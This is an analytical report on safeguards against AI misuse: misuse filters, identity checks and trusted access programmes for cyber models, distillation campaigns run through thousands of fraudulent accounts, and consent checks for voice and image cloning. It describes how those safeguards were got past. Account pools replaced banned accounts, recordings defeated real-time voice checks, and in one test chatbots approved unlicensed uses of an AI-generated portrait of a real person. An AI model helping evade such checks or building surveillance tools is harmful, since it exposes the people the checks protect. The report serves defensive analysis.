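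A filter that raises many false alarms can still be worth using. Turning away 105 honest people to stop one phishing email would be absurd, especially when the fraudster can write the email by hand, but it might be worth it if the one request would have helped somebody make a weapon that kills thousands. This is the reasoning behind Anthropic's one-in-a-million rule and its safety margin. A company can also respond to a flag without blocking the request, for example by sending it to a human reviewer, but then somebody has to read 100,940 conversations to find the 950 that were flagged correctly.

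The example is also optimistic about the filter's accuracy. If an honest user and a malicious one send exactly the same words, a filter that sees only those words must flag both or neither. It can flag 95% of malicious requests and only 1% of honest ones only if the malicious requests tend to differ in some visible way, for instance by being more specific about a victim. Opportunists may well leave such clues in their requests, but determined users have every reason to remove them.

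### Biology research that the filter let through

Anthropic's September report gives five examples of biology research that could support weapons development. All five involved users in regions that Anthropic doesn't serve, or accounts that hid who was behind them. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't assert that any of them intended harm.

In two of the cases, the filter worked roughly as Anthropic intended. It blocked requests for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. It also kept a researcher planning risky bird flu experiments from using the company's better models. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of the weakest models, which Anthropic estimates provided mainly clerical help.

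The filter did much less in the other three cases. One customer of an account reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour, for research on the group of viruses that includes smallpox. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the findings could be just as useful to somebody who wanted to strengthen one. The filter didn't block the drafting. The remaining two cases involved toxins, and one also involved a viral protein. In both, the work went ahead "largely unimpeded".

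Anthropic says its filter worked as intended in the two toxin cases. The filter is meant to keep novices from obtaining known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, whereas these researchers were studying new compounds that might become either medicines or poisons. A filter strict enough to stop them would also stop people developing painkillers. Anthropic, which can see what its own filters miss, concludes that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use areas, so a filter can't allow all the beneficial work while blocking the harmful work. This is close to Wybitul's dilemma. Anthropic now thinks that trusted access programmes are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities.

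Some of the warning signs were visible, but they were spread over many exchanges. One researcher using Claude to write quarterly progress reports told it to keep the descriptions of the toxin and the viral protein vague. That could have an innocent reason, such as protecting unpublished work, but it looks worse alongside a state research programme and an account that evaded regional restrictions. Investigators could put these facts together, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about judging accounts.

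A system would have trouble identifying every harmful use even if it knew what each user intended. Anthropic mentions Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. If they had been able to ask an AI model for help, they could have described their intentions truthfully and still contributed to a weapon.

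### Surveillance software in Iran

Anthropic also banned 16 accounts that belonged to two linked units. It assessed with high confidence that both units were associated with Iranian paramilitary and domestic security bodies. One unit belonged to an organisation that claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year.

Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic admits its safeguards did not block many of the requests for surveillance software. One unit used Claude to build a web interface for Arman, a case-management system whose files recorded people's national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts. The other built a tool for matching phone numbers to identities, and a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times utility while harvesting the identities of social media users. Its members put the extension into use.

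The web interface is an example of a dual-use request. A hospital or a legal charity needs much the same screens for searching records and updating files, and similar code works whether a file describes a patient or a dissident. Claude would have had to recognise Arman's purpose to refuse the request. Some field names might have been a clue, but a developer can ask for help with a search box without mentioning them.

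That excuse is weaker for the browser extension and for another of the unit's tools, a phishing page that collected national IDs. Software that tricks people into handing over their identity has few honest uses, so a filter could reasonably block it no matter who asks. Anthropic doesn't publish the requests, so it is unclear how much of each tool's purpose Claude could see. Better training could prevent a repeat if the purpose was visible, but if the unit asked only for ordinary pieces of code, that training would mostly lead to more refusals for ordinary programmers.

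The refusals of profiling were also incomplete. The unit working on Arman used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and identify 39 opposition and diaspora accounts, which gave a security service a list of people to watch. The method, counting who replies to whom, is standard in social science and marketing.

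## Whom do identity checks and restricted access keep out?

Identity checks and restricted access mainly keep out people who don't qualify and won't cheat. They make cheating harder for everyone else, though sometimes a cheater only has to buy a new account, and they do little to stop someone who qualifies honestly and then does harm. Developers use them because they often can't tell from the wording of a dual-use request whether it came from a defender or an attacker.

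### From an email address to an invitation

Developers can require different amounts of proof before they let someone use a model. The usual steps, from weakest to strongest, are an email account, a payment card, a region block, an identity document, vetting of the applicant's institution, and an invitation.

An email check confirms only that someone can read messages sent to that address, and the same person may have hundreds of others. It does give the company an account to suspend.

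A successful card payment doesn't prove who the user is, because the card may belong to someone else. Anthropic says that networks that opened Claude accounts in bulk used fake and stolen cards.

A region block turns away customers who appear to be in a particular country, but their apparent location can be wrong. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot still secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

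An identity document shows that a person of that name exists, and a matching photograph taken during the check suggests that this person is the applicant, but neither shows who will use the account later. Anthropic can require identity verification when it detects signs of abuse, such as resale of Claude or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail.

In institutional vetting, the developer considers the applicant's employer and intended work. OpenAI may ask about an organisation's cybersecurity capabilities and the defensive tasks it plans, and approval isn't automatic. This can establish that the organisation is real and has a plausible need, but the developer learns much less about each employee who will use the model.

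The developer chooses which organisations to invite, usually because it already knows them. An invitation is the hardest step to fake, but requiring one also excludes nearly everyone, including most people with a good reason to use the model.

None of these steps tests what a person intends to do, and a fraudster can have a valid passport. Checking identity helps mainly by making the threat of punishment credible, because the company knows whom to ban and the police know whom to investigate. That can deter an opportunist with a career to lose, but it has much less effect on someone who works for a foreign intelligence service, whose employer won't punish them for work it assigned.

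### Who gets the strongest cybersecurity models

Trusted access programmes use the upper steps to give vetted people capabilities that developers withhold from the public. The largest are for cybersecurity and have changed several times in 2026.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February. By April, OpenAI was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued against centrally deciding "who gets to defend themselves". Anthropic was much more restrictive that month, giving Claude Mythos Preview only to invited organisations through Project Glasswing, a scheme to secure important software. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported about 40 such organisations, while Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026) reported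 about 50. Anthropic later extended the scheme to around 150 more.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) showed that the same request could get different responses depending on the user's level of access. When an ordinary user asked for code to exploit a published security hole, the model refused and offered defensive tools. It gave a vetted defender the code, but declined to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, used the code to break into a test server. Nothing in the request proved that the user had permission to attack the website. OpenAI acknowledges that wider access requires more confidence about who users are, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

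OpenAI's programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the filters on general models, while Daybreak Red offers models trained for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of requests for advanced work, such as getting past a login, without Blue access and 2.0% with it. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, answered 95.0%. A Red user therefore meets few refusals, so safety depends much more on admitting the right people and monitoring what they do.

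The latest Red model, GPT-6 Cyber, makes access restrictions more important. Researchers used it to develop working exploits for 948 security holes in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of them were previously unknown, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). At launch on 5 November, OpenAI offered the model to a select group of Red customers and planned to include the rest within weeks. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* still lists a separate approval for the model.

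OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes training the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. That should prevent a careless tester from accidentally accessing a neighbour's network, but a dishonest tester can include that network in the scope.

On 6 October, Anthropic replaced Glasswing and its older programme for security professionals with a single scheme. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and later models. Higher tiers have fewer blocks but stricter identity and security requirements, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026).

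| Programme | Who can get in | What they get | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved adults and organisations | General models with looser cyber filters | OpenAI was widening tests of GPT-6 Astra in November 2026 |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved applicants with advanced, authorised work | Models trained for cybersecurity | Red organisations can use GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval |
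| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Help with defence, such as analysing malware | Users must stop using API keys by 15 December 2026 |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only | Help with simulated attacks | Open to applications since October 2026 |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Applicants who meet the strictest requirements | The fewest blocks | Open to applications since October 2026 |
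| Google, Fairwind | Vetted defenders | Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails | Running in November 2026 |
| White House, trusted partners | Companies that the administration accepts | New models before their public release | Companies were unsure how it worked in September 2026 |

Biology has a similar arrangement. In November 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2 and invited biomedical research organisations to apply for access. The general public gets Fable 5.2, the same model with stronger safeguards. Vetting is awkward in this field because it largely checks whether applicants are competent scientists, and the researchers whose toxin work worried Anthropic were also competent scientists.

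The White House programme is the hardest to assess. In July, CNBC reported that the Trump administration had begun dictating which companies could use the newest models, a decision developers had previously made. A White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of the story. By September, membership of the "trusted partner" programme was in great demand, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described widespread uncertainty about it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had also finished a voluntary framework for testing models in August but hadn't published it. Outsiders can't judge what a place on the list proves without knowing how companies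 qualify.

### 24,000 false customers

In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese AI developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000 of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and MiniMax for over 13 million. They were training their own models on Claude's answers (known as distillation), which breaks Anthropic's usage policy.

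Anthropic attributed a later campaign to Alibaba, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July, more than nine times the February total. At its peak, the campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

Dividing the exchanges by the accounts shows how differently these campaigns would have looked to somebody inspecting a single customer.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
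|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, disclosed in February | Over 16 million in total | About 24,000 | About 670 in total |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million a day | More than 3,500 | About 860 a day |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 a day |
| Moonshot, relaying its customers' requests over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 a day |

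An account that sends 860 requests a day averages one every 100 seconds, day and night. No person keeps that up, though a company's automated software easily might. Six requests a day is fewer than many people send in a morning. A limit on each account's use could therefore catch Alibaba's accounts but miss almost all of Moonshot's.

The averages hide some variation, and the networks mixed in traffic from unrelated customers. Still, the averages explain why Anthropic looked for links between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Linking accounts is a better use of identity than checking it at sign-up, because it can expose one organisation behind thousands of names.

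Fraudsters also exploited access that Anthropic had meant for deserving customers, most often through educational accounts, start-up organisations and security research programmes. Anthropic has tightened verification for all three.

### Why a banned customer comes back

Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Many of these accounts belong to proxy services, which resell access to people the developer won't serve. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each account that Anthropic banned.

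If an account costs *c* to open and handles *n* exchanges before it is banned, it adds *c*/*n* to the price of each exchange. Suppose a new account costs $5 (an invented price) and lasts one day at Alibaba's peak rate of 860 exchanges per account. That adds about 0.6 cents per exchange. Replacing all 3,500 accounts every day would cost $17,500 a day, which a large technology company could easily afford.

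A developer can make this much more expensive by raising *c* or lowering *n*. If opening an account required a real person's documents and cost $200, replacing the same accounts daily would cost $700,000. If the developer instead caught $5 accounts after 20 exchanges, 3 million exchanges a day would take 150,000 new accounts, which would cost $750,000.

Anthropic requires suspicious accounts to verify their identity, blocks requests that its filters associate with distillation, and tries to act against a whole organisation at once. It also gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes stolen answers less useful.

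Identity checks and restricted access work best against someone who needs millions of answers. A fraudster who wants one convincing fake invoice needs only a handful, and would have them long before any ban. Even a $200 account might be worth buying if the invoice brings in $50,000.

### A stolen key and a contractor's access

Some intruders get past identity checks by using someone else's credentials. Companies usually connect their software to a model with an API key, a secret string of characters that works like a password. Criminals associated with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransoms, stole one target's AI keys from its software suppliers. They used one of the keys for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, probed another company's systems and continued attacking a nonprofit they had already breached, Anthropic reports.

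Anthropic would have seen requests from an established customer, so a passport check at sign-up would not have helped and might have made the account look safer. The useful defences are making credentials harder to steal and quickly noticing when a customer's behaviour changes. OpenAI has required hardware security keys, small physical devices needed to log in, for individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September. Anthropic's ban on API keys in its Defense Access tier addresses credential theft more directly.

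In April 2026, while Anthropic was limiting access to its Mythos Preview model to invited organisations, unauthorised users reached it through a contractor. The contractor's access was legitimate, so a stricter identity check on the contractor would not necessarily have helped.

Vetting organisations always leaves this gap, because the developer approves a company, which then decides who gets access. Suppose that 50 approved organisations each give 20 people access, and that each person has a one-in-1,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a year. The chance that at least one of these 1,000 people does so is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. With 200 organisations, it would be 98%. The real numbers are unknown, and people's mistakes aren't independent, but the risk grows quickly with the number of people, even when each of them is quite trustworthy.

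Developers try to limit how far access spreads. Daybreak customers may not resell access or share it with outsiders. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, some approved security companies may use the models on behalf of their clients but must keep the access themselves. These rules reduce the number of people with a login, but the developer still depends on each approved company to control its own staff and suppliers.

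### Real names and bad intentions

Identity checks are least able to stop a real person who passes every check and means harm. There is little public evidence of this happening. Anthropic's September report on misuse contains no clear example of someone joining a trusted access programme under their own name and then using that access for an attack.

The nearest evidence concerns another ShinyHunters affiliate, who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. Companies pay these bounties to outsiders who report security holes. If the claim is true, this person had a record of legitimate security work, which a security researcher might offer as proof of good character.

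The criminal's word is poor evidence, and there is no indication that they applied to a trusted access programme. But the case shows why professional history is an imperfect guide to intentions. The skills needed to find security flaws and report them for a reward are much the same as those needed to exploit them for ransom, and one person can do both in the same month.

Once such a person has access, a developer has to rely on monitoring. Monitoring is difficult because approved users are supposed to do things that look like attacks. Someone with Red access who asks for an exploit is using the service as intended, unless the target's owner never agreed. Developers could ask for a signed authorisation for each target, but they would have to check whether the signature was real.

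### Why Fable and Mythos had almost no misuse

Anthropic's report contains some encouraging evidence for restrictions. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud and surveillance. Nearly all of them used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, except in one distillation case.

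Access control can't be the main reason for Fable's good record, because Fable is generally available. Its stronger filters are a better explanation. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity abilities and gave up after the filters made the results worse. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

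Restricted access probably did help for Mythos. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which the general public could use. A proxy service can't easily open thousands of accounts for a model that requires an approved organisation. The April incident doesn't contradict this record, because people can use a model without permission and not do anything Anthropic would count as a malicious operation.

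The absence of other misuse is weak evidence that vetting works, because Mythos had been available to relatively few people and for at most five of the nine months in the report. Suppose that 4,000 people had access and that one user in 10,000 is malicious. Even if vetting had no effect, the expected number of malicious users would be 0.4, and there would be a 67% chance of having none.

Anthropic may also have missed some misuse, since harmful work by an approved security tester would be among the hardest to notice. The record is reasonable evidence that restricted access stops mass abuse by fake customers, but it provides little evidence about whether it stops the rare insider who might do the most damage.

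### What honest users give up

Each stricter level of access control burdens honest people. An identity check requires them to hand over documents that somebody could steal. Trusted access programmes can require more. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain data, and OpenAI may limit its most permissive models for customers who don't want it to keep any record of their requests.

Developers have a good reason to keep conversations, since they can't investigate the ones they haven't kept. But a security firm's conversations may describe unfixed security holes in its clients' systems. Storing them with a developer creates another place where an attacker could steal them, and the clients may never have been asked for permission.

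The checks also exclude people who would do useful work. Anthropic's Red Team Access accepts only organisations, so a freelance tester can't apply alone, however good their record. People who use the public models instead often run into filters. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

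Institutional vetting also disadvantages small organisations, because it favours applicants with a security team, a suitable login system and time to fill in forms. A rural hospital may have none of these and still be an attractive target. In September, OpenAI announced a $1 billion commitment that includes subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. The training and support matter as much as the subsidy, because a hospital that can't complete the application can't use the discount.

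Secret criteria make exclusion harder to challenge. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies that had read the White House's unpublished framework by September were mostly large, and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. A coalition from the left and the right wanted the administration to publish the framework. Publication would help a rejected company see whether it had failed a security requirement or lacked the right connections.

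Region blocks are the least selective of these measures. They apply equally to a student in Shanghai and a state hacker, and the student may have fewer ways around them. People who turn to resellers often lose their privacy. Some proxy services secretly save their customers' conversations and sell the transcripts to AI developers. The Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts to train its models.

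## What does checking a person's consent to use of their voice or image prevent?

A consent check can keep a company's tool from copying someone who hasn't agreed, but only if the company confirms that the person agreeing is the person in the sample. An identity check verifies the customer, but the people whose voices and faces are copied usually aren't customers, and many never learn that anyone asked for the copy. Most companies also check consent only once, when the customer makes the copy, so the check doesn't limit what the customer does with it later.

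### A ticked box

In the weakest design, customers tick a box to declare that they have the speaker's permission. The company does not verify that the speaker knows about the request or has agreed to it.

In a test published in March 2025, Consumer Reports tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio with six services. Four of them (ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify) asked users only to tick a box or make a similar declaration, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Users who lied also gave little identifying information, since most of the companies required only a name and an email address, according to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*. NBC Miami reported that four of the six services made a clone for free. ElevenLabs charged $5 and Resemble AI charged $1.

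The other two services did more to check consent. Resemble AI required audio recorded in real time, but the investigators easily got past this by using a recording. Descript required a specific spoken statement of consent, which NBC Miami describes as difficult to fake without a clone from another service. Four other services in the same test would have supplied that clone.

The test used only one person's voice, and it showed what the services allowed but didn't measure how often criminals take advantage of it. A small sample is still enough to show that a user can falsely declare consent by ticking a box.

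### A recorded statement

A recording gives the company something to examine. There are three things it can check:

- whether the speaker said the words the company asked for
- whether the voice is the one in the sample
- whether a person is speaking now, as opposed to somebody playing old audio

A service that skips any of these checks leaves a gap, and companies have skipped each of them. Ahmed (2024), testifying to the US Senate for Resemble AI, said that the company compares the consent clip with the other samples and blocks the customer if the voices differ. That comparison can't catch a genuine recording of the right person, which is roughly what the investigators used a year later. Speechify's API, which developers build into their own products, checked the words but not the voice, so an account holder could read the phrase in the speaker's place. Speechify announced in its API changelog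 in August 2026 that the system now compares the voices too.

Descript still uses a recorded statement. According to Descript's *Create a custom voice clone*, a collaborator who can't record in the app may send in a recording, and everybody uses the same wording. The speaker asks for an artificial voice "that I can use", even when a colleague will type the words. The statement includes no project, customer or date. Microsoft's approach for its personal voice feature is better because speakers must acknowledge that the particular customer will create and use their voice.

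Any consent check that relies on speech excludes some people who might want a voice clone. Descript won't make one for someone who has died or who can't record the consent statement. People who have already lost their speech can't read a statement aloud, though they are among those who could benefit most from voice cloning.

### A live match between speaker and sample

The stronger voice checks ask a person to read a new phrase aloud, then compare that recording with the voice to be cloned. For its professional clones, ElevenLabs gives customers ten seconds to read a displayed text aloud and compares the result with the audio they uploaded, according to ElevenLabs' *Create a perfect digital copy of your voice*. Customers get five attempts before they have to ask the company to verify the voice manually.

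The number of attempts matters because voice matching is sometimes wrong. If the system wrongly accepted a different speaker 1% of the time (an invented figure) and the attempts were independent, an impostor would have a 1 − 0.99^5 = 4.9% chance of passing within five attempts. In practice, someone who sounds nothing like the victim would probably fail every time, while a sibling might do much better.

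Speechify's current API issues a phrase that expires quickly and works only once. Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* explains that the company transcribes the recording of the phrase, compares the voice with the sample and keeps the recording as evidence. Hugging Face's "voice consent gate" goes further by making the clone from the consent recording itself, so the person who agrees is necessarily the person whose voice the system copies. Hugging Face also recommends accepting audio only from a microphone, so that nobody can upload a doctored file.

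A fresh phrase also lets speakers hear what they are agreeing to. One reader commented under Hugging Face's post that people he hardly knew had asked him for seemingly random recordings of his voice. It is harder to trick someone into recording a sentence that mentions voice cloning.

Matching a live speaker to the voice still can't show that the speaker agreed freely. An employee pressured by their boss will pass, because they are the right person saying the right words. Once the speaker passes Hugging Face's consent gate, the customer can type anything for the voice to say.

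Not all six services in the Consumer Reports test have moved to stronger checks. ElevenLabs still accepts a declaration for quick clones. Limebear's *Instant vs. Professional Voice Cloning* describes such a clone as a "convincing likeness". Meta bought the maker of PlayHT in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Meta acquires voice generator startup PlayAI*. PlayHT was due to close by the end of that year, according to Ramesh's post on a competitor's blog, *Affected by Play AI / Play HT’s acquisition by Meta?*

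| Service | Check in the March 2025 test | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Declaration | Declaration for quick clones, live match for professional ones |
| Speechify | Declaration | Live match in the API since September 2026; declaration and an unverified script in its Studio product in July 2026 |
| PlayHT | Declaration | Due to close by 31 December 2025 |
| Lovo | Declaration | As in the test |
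| Resemble AI | Real-time recording | As in the test; the company described a voice comparison in 2024 |
| Descript | Recorded statement | Recorded statement, which a collaborator may send in |

### The complaint against Speechify

On 27 July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify. Law students at UCLA prepared the complaint. They opened accounts, cloned the voices of a private person and of Joe Biden, and used the Biden clone to repeat the message from the fake New Hampshire call.

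The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) alleges that Speechify Studio, Speechify's product for making voiceovers, displayed a script for the speaker to read but accepted audio that didn't match it. Customers then ticked a box and typed a name, but they could type any name. The testers also entered scripts from well-known frauds, including a grandchild begging for bail money, and Speechify's voices read all of them without a warning. Speechify advertised that customers could "clone anyone's voice in seconds".

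The complaint argues that Speechify's practices are unfair and deceptive. Under the FTC's standard, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. This standard fits voice cloning by strangers well, since the people whose voices are cloned have no account and no way to opt out. The complaint calls the script and the box deceptive because a reasonable customer would assume that Speechify was verifying consent.

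The deception argument seems weaker. A fraudster who ticks the box isn't deceived about whether they have permission, and the victim never sees the box. The argument is stronger for honest customers who chose Speechify because they thought it took consent seriously.

Consumer Federation of America (2026) supports its case with the $3.5 billion that Americans reported losing to impersonation scams in 2025. That figure includes scams that involve no AI, so it indicates how large the problem is but not how much Speechify contributes to it. The tests are much better evidence because they show directly what Speechify allowed.

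Speechify switched off the old consent form in its API on 23 September, about two months after the complaint. It gave developers less than its usual 12 months' notice because it considered unchecked cloning "a safety liability, not just an old shape". The announcement covers the API, so it doesn't show whether Studio, the product in the complaint, has also changed. The switch-off doesn't affect existing clones, so anyone who cloned a stranger's voice before the deadline could keep using it.

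### A licence checked at each use

A voice actor might agree to let a clone of their voice narrate an audiobook but be horrified to hear it in a political advert. None of the checks above distinguishes between these uses, because they all happen only when the customer makes the clone. The alternative is to record what the person agreed to and check that record before every use.

Ren (2026), in *Consent as Continuing Governance*, proposes five controls for a licence of this kind:

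- **Scope:** the system compares each use with the purpose, channel, duration and form that the person permitted.
- **Provenance:** somebody can trace the file and its alterations back to a recorded origin.
- **Attribution:** the output carries information about its AI origin and about who holds the rights.
- **Settlement:** the system records each use so that the parties can match it to the agreed payment.
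- **Revocation:** the person can narrow or withdraw permission, and later requests fail.

Ren tested scope, provenance and revocation on five chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Kimi. Each received a picture of Ren and a request from a fictional marketing team to use it in either a conference programme or a skincare advert. In some runs, a licence record showed that Ren had agreed, refused, agreed only to the other use, or withdrawn permission. In others, there was no record, or only the team's claim that she had agreed verbally.

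When the prompt stated that using a real person's likeness requires valid permission, the chatbots in the main test approved all 60 authorised requests and none of the 300 unauthorised ones. Adding the other wordings, a Chinese version and an edited photo brought the total to 540 unauthorised requests, and the chatbots approved none of them. If the runs were independent, this would suggest a rate of mistaken approvals below about 0.6%. But they reused three pictures of one person, so the rate for the general public could be quite different.

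When the rule was not stated, the chatbots wrote the advertising material in 12 of 75 unauthorised cases. ChatGPT wrote nine of these, each with a caveat about the licence, but the caveat does not help the person in the advert.

One failure involved an AI-generated portrait of Ren. With the rule in place but no licence on file, the chatbots approved none of 29 requests. When Ren added a provenance record, they approved 5 of 30, and they approved 8 of 30 when the record also named the marketing team as owner of the image file. All 13 approvals were for the AI-generated portrait. The chatbots reasoned that an AI-made picture didn't show a real person, although it was recognisably Ren, so they treated a label meant to warn people about fakes as a reason to skip the consent check.

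This is a small pilot, so it shows that the mistake occurs but not how common it is. Ren is also involved in a commercial project on licensing artists' likenesses. The bigger limitation for judging safeguards is that the licence was only text in the prompt, which the chatbots had no way to verify. The experiment therefore shows that they can apply a genuine record, but not that they would notice a forged one. If customers supply the record themselves, the system still relies on their word, as it would with a ticked box, but asks for more details.

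A registry outside the customer's control would address this. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Sony AI, describes one for creative work. One AI agent would identify the people and works mentioned in a user's request, and a second would look up their conditions in the registry. Anyone missing from the registry would count as having said no. Rights holders could change their conditions, set an end date or withdraw.

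In one example, a user asks for Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of Grimes, a musician who lets fans use her voice on certain terms. Grimes allows her voice with the user's own original material but not with somebody else's song, so the system refuses and guides the user towards a request she would permit. A yes-or-no consent record could not include this condition.

Hutiri and colleagues illustrate the design but don't test it, and they acknowledge its difficulties. Co-owners of a work may disagree, somebody has to run the registry across countries with different laws, and nobody has established how accurately such a system could verify requests or how well it could withstand attempts to manipulate it. The user would also state where they planned to publish the result, and a dishonest user could lie, for example by saying it was for a private birthday party.

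A more serious gap for ordinary people is that the proposal counts any photo the user took as original material and assumes consent. That makes sense for a landscape photographer, but it would let a pupil upload a picture they took of a classmate. This criticism may be unfair, since the proposal is about artists' rights, but anyone who uses the design for image editing would need to add a check on who is in the picture.

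### Sexual images and Grok

In late 2025, people used Grok to produce sexualised images of women and children without their consent. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X, his social media platform. The images followed the launch of Grok Imagine, which makes pictures from text and alters photos that users upload. Many of the images were public on X and spread quickly, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Generative AI Still Struggles With Intent and Harm*.

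Usually one company makes an image and another runs the platform that spreads it, but here Musk's companies did most of both. They could have blocked the edits, held back the results or removed them from X. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6% of global annual revenue. Authorities in Britain, France, India, Malaysia and Brazil also raised concerns.

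One of xAI's responses was to restrict image generation and editing for non-paying users. Requiring payment may deter opportunists, but it doesn't show whether the woman in a photo agreed to the use of her image.

A real consent check for photos would work like the live voice match, requiring the person in the picture to appear on camera and agree to the edit. For sexual images of children, the only appropriate safeguard is a block, because a child's agreement wouldn't make the image acceptable. For adults, blocking sexual edits of uploaded photos is much simpler than checking consent.

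Ren's results suggest that a model might enforce a ban on undressing real people and still fail to apply it to an AI-generated portrait of a real woman, because it classifies the picture as showing no real person. Ren didn't test sexual images or image generation, so this is only a possibility, but a developer could easily test for it. Ren recommends stating explicitly that the rule covers any recognisable person, however the picture was made.

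Consent checks don't help with tools built to make nude images of people without their consent, such as DeepNude and the "nudify" apps that pupils have used on classmates. The makers of these tools would lose most of their customers if they required approval from the person in the photo, so they would not enforce a consent box even if their sites had one.

### What the law adds after a check has failed

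In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. This gives victims a remedy regardless of which tool made the image or whether that tool checked for consent.

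But the victim has to discover the image before they can report it, and it can spread through a school within 48 hours. A platform's duty to remove an image also doesn't cover one that stays on the culprit's phone. In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 applies before an image is shared. It makes it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, though the police still have to find out that the image exists.

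Laws against the tools themselves could prevent more, since one app may have thousands of users. The San Francisco City Attorney's 2024 lawsuit took this approach. A court can close a website within its jurisdiction, but copies of the underlying open models remain on people's computers.

For voices, the complaint against Speechify cites Tennessee's ELVIS Act and digital forgery laws in Pennsylvania and Washington State. These laws might give a person a claim over an unauthorised clone even if it never tricked anyone into sending money. They matter most when the victim can identify who made the clone, and a company's records can help with that. ElevenLabs has a form for reporting unauthorised use of a voice. Speechify offers a public tool that detects its own hidden watermark in a recording, as California's AI Transparency Act requires. The tool can show a victim that a clone came from Speechify,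 which may hold a consent recording or may never have asked for one. It doesn't detect clones made with other services.

Transparency laws mostly require disclosure rather than consent. The EU's AI Act requires a machine-readable mark on some AI-generated content and disclosure of deepfakes. New York requires advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", but defines these as digital humans who aren't recognisable as a real person. Neither rule requires a check that the person shown gave permission, and labelling a fake nude doesn't stop it from humiliating that person.

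### Harm that a sound check doesn't stop

Even a check that never confuses two voices leaves four kinds of harm, and they call for different remedies.

| Harm | Example | What might still help |
|---|---|---|
| The tool has no check | A fraudster uses an open model on their own computer | Detection during the call, and banks that delay suspicious transfers |
| Somebody forges or coerces consent | An abusive partner stands beside the speaker as they read the phrase | A way for the speaker to cancel the clone privately |
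| The use goes beyond the agreement | A studio puts an audiobook narrator's voice in an advert | A licence checked at each use |
| The speaker harms other people | A fraudster clones their own voice and makes thousands of calls | Filters on the script, and limits on mass calling |
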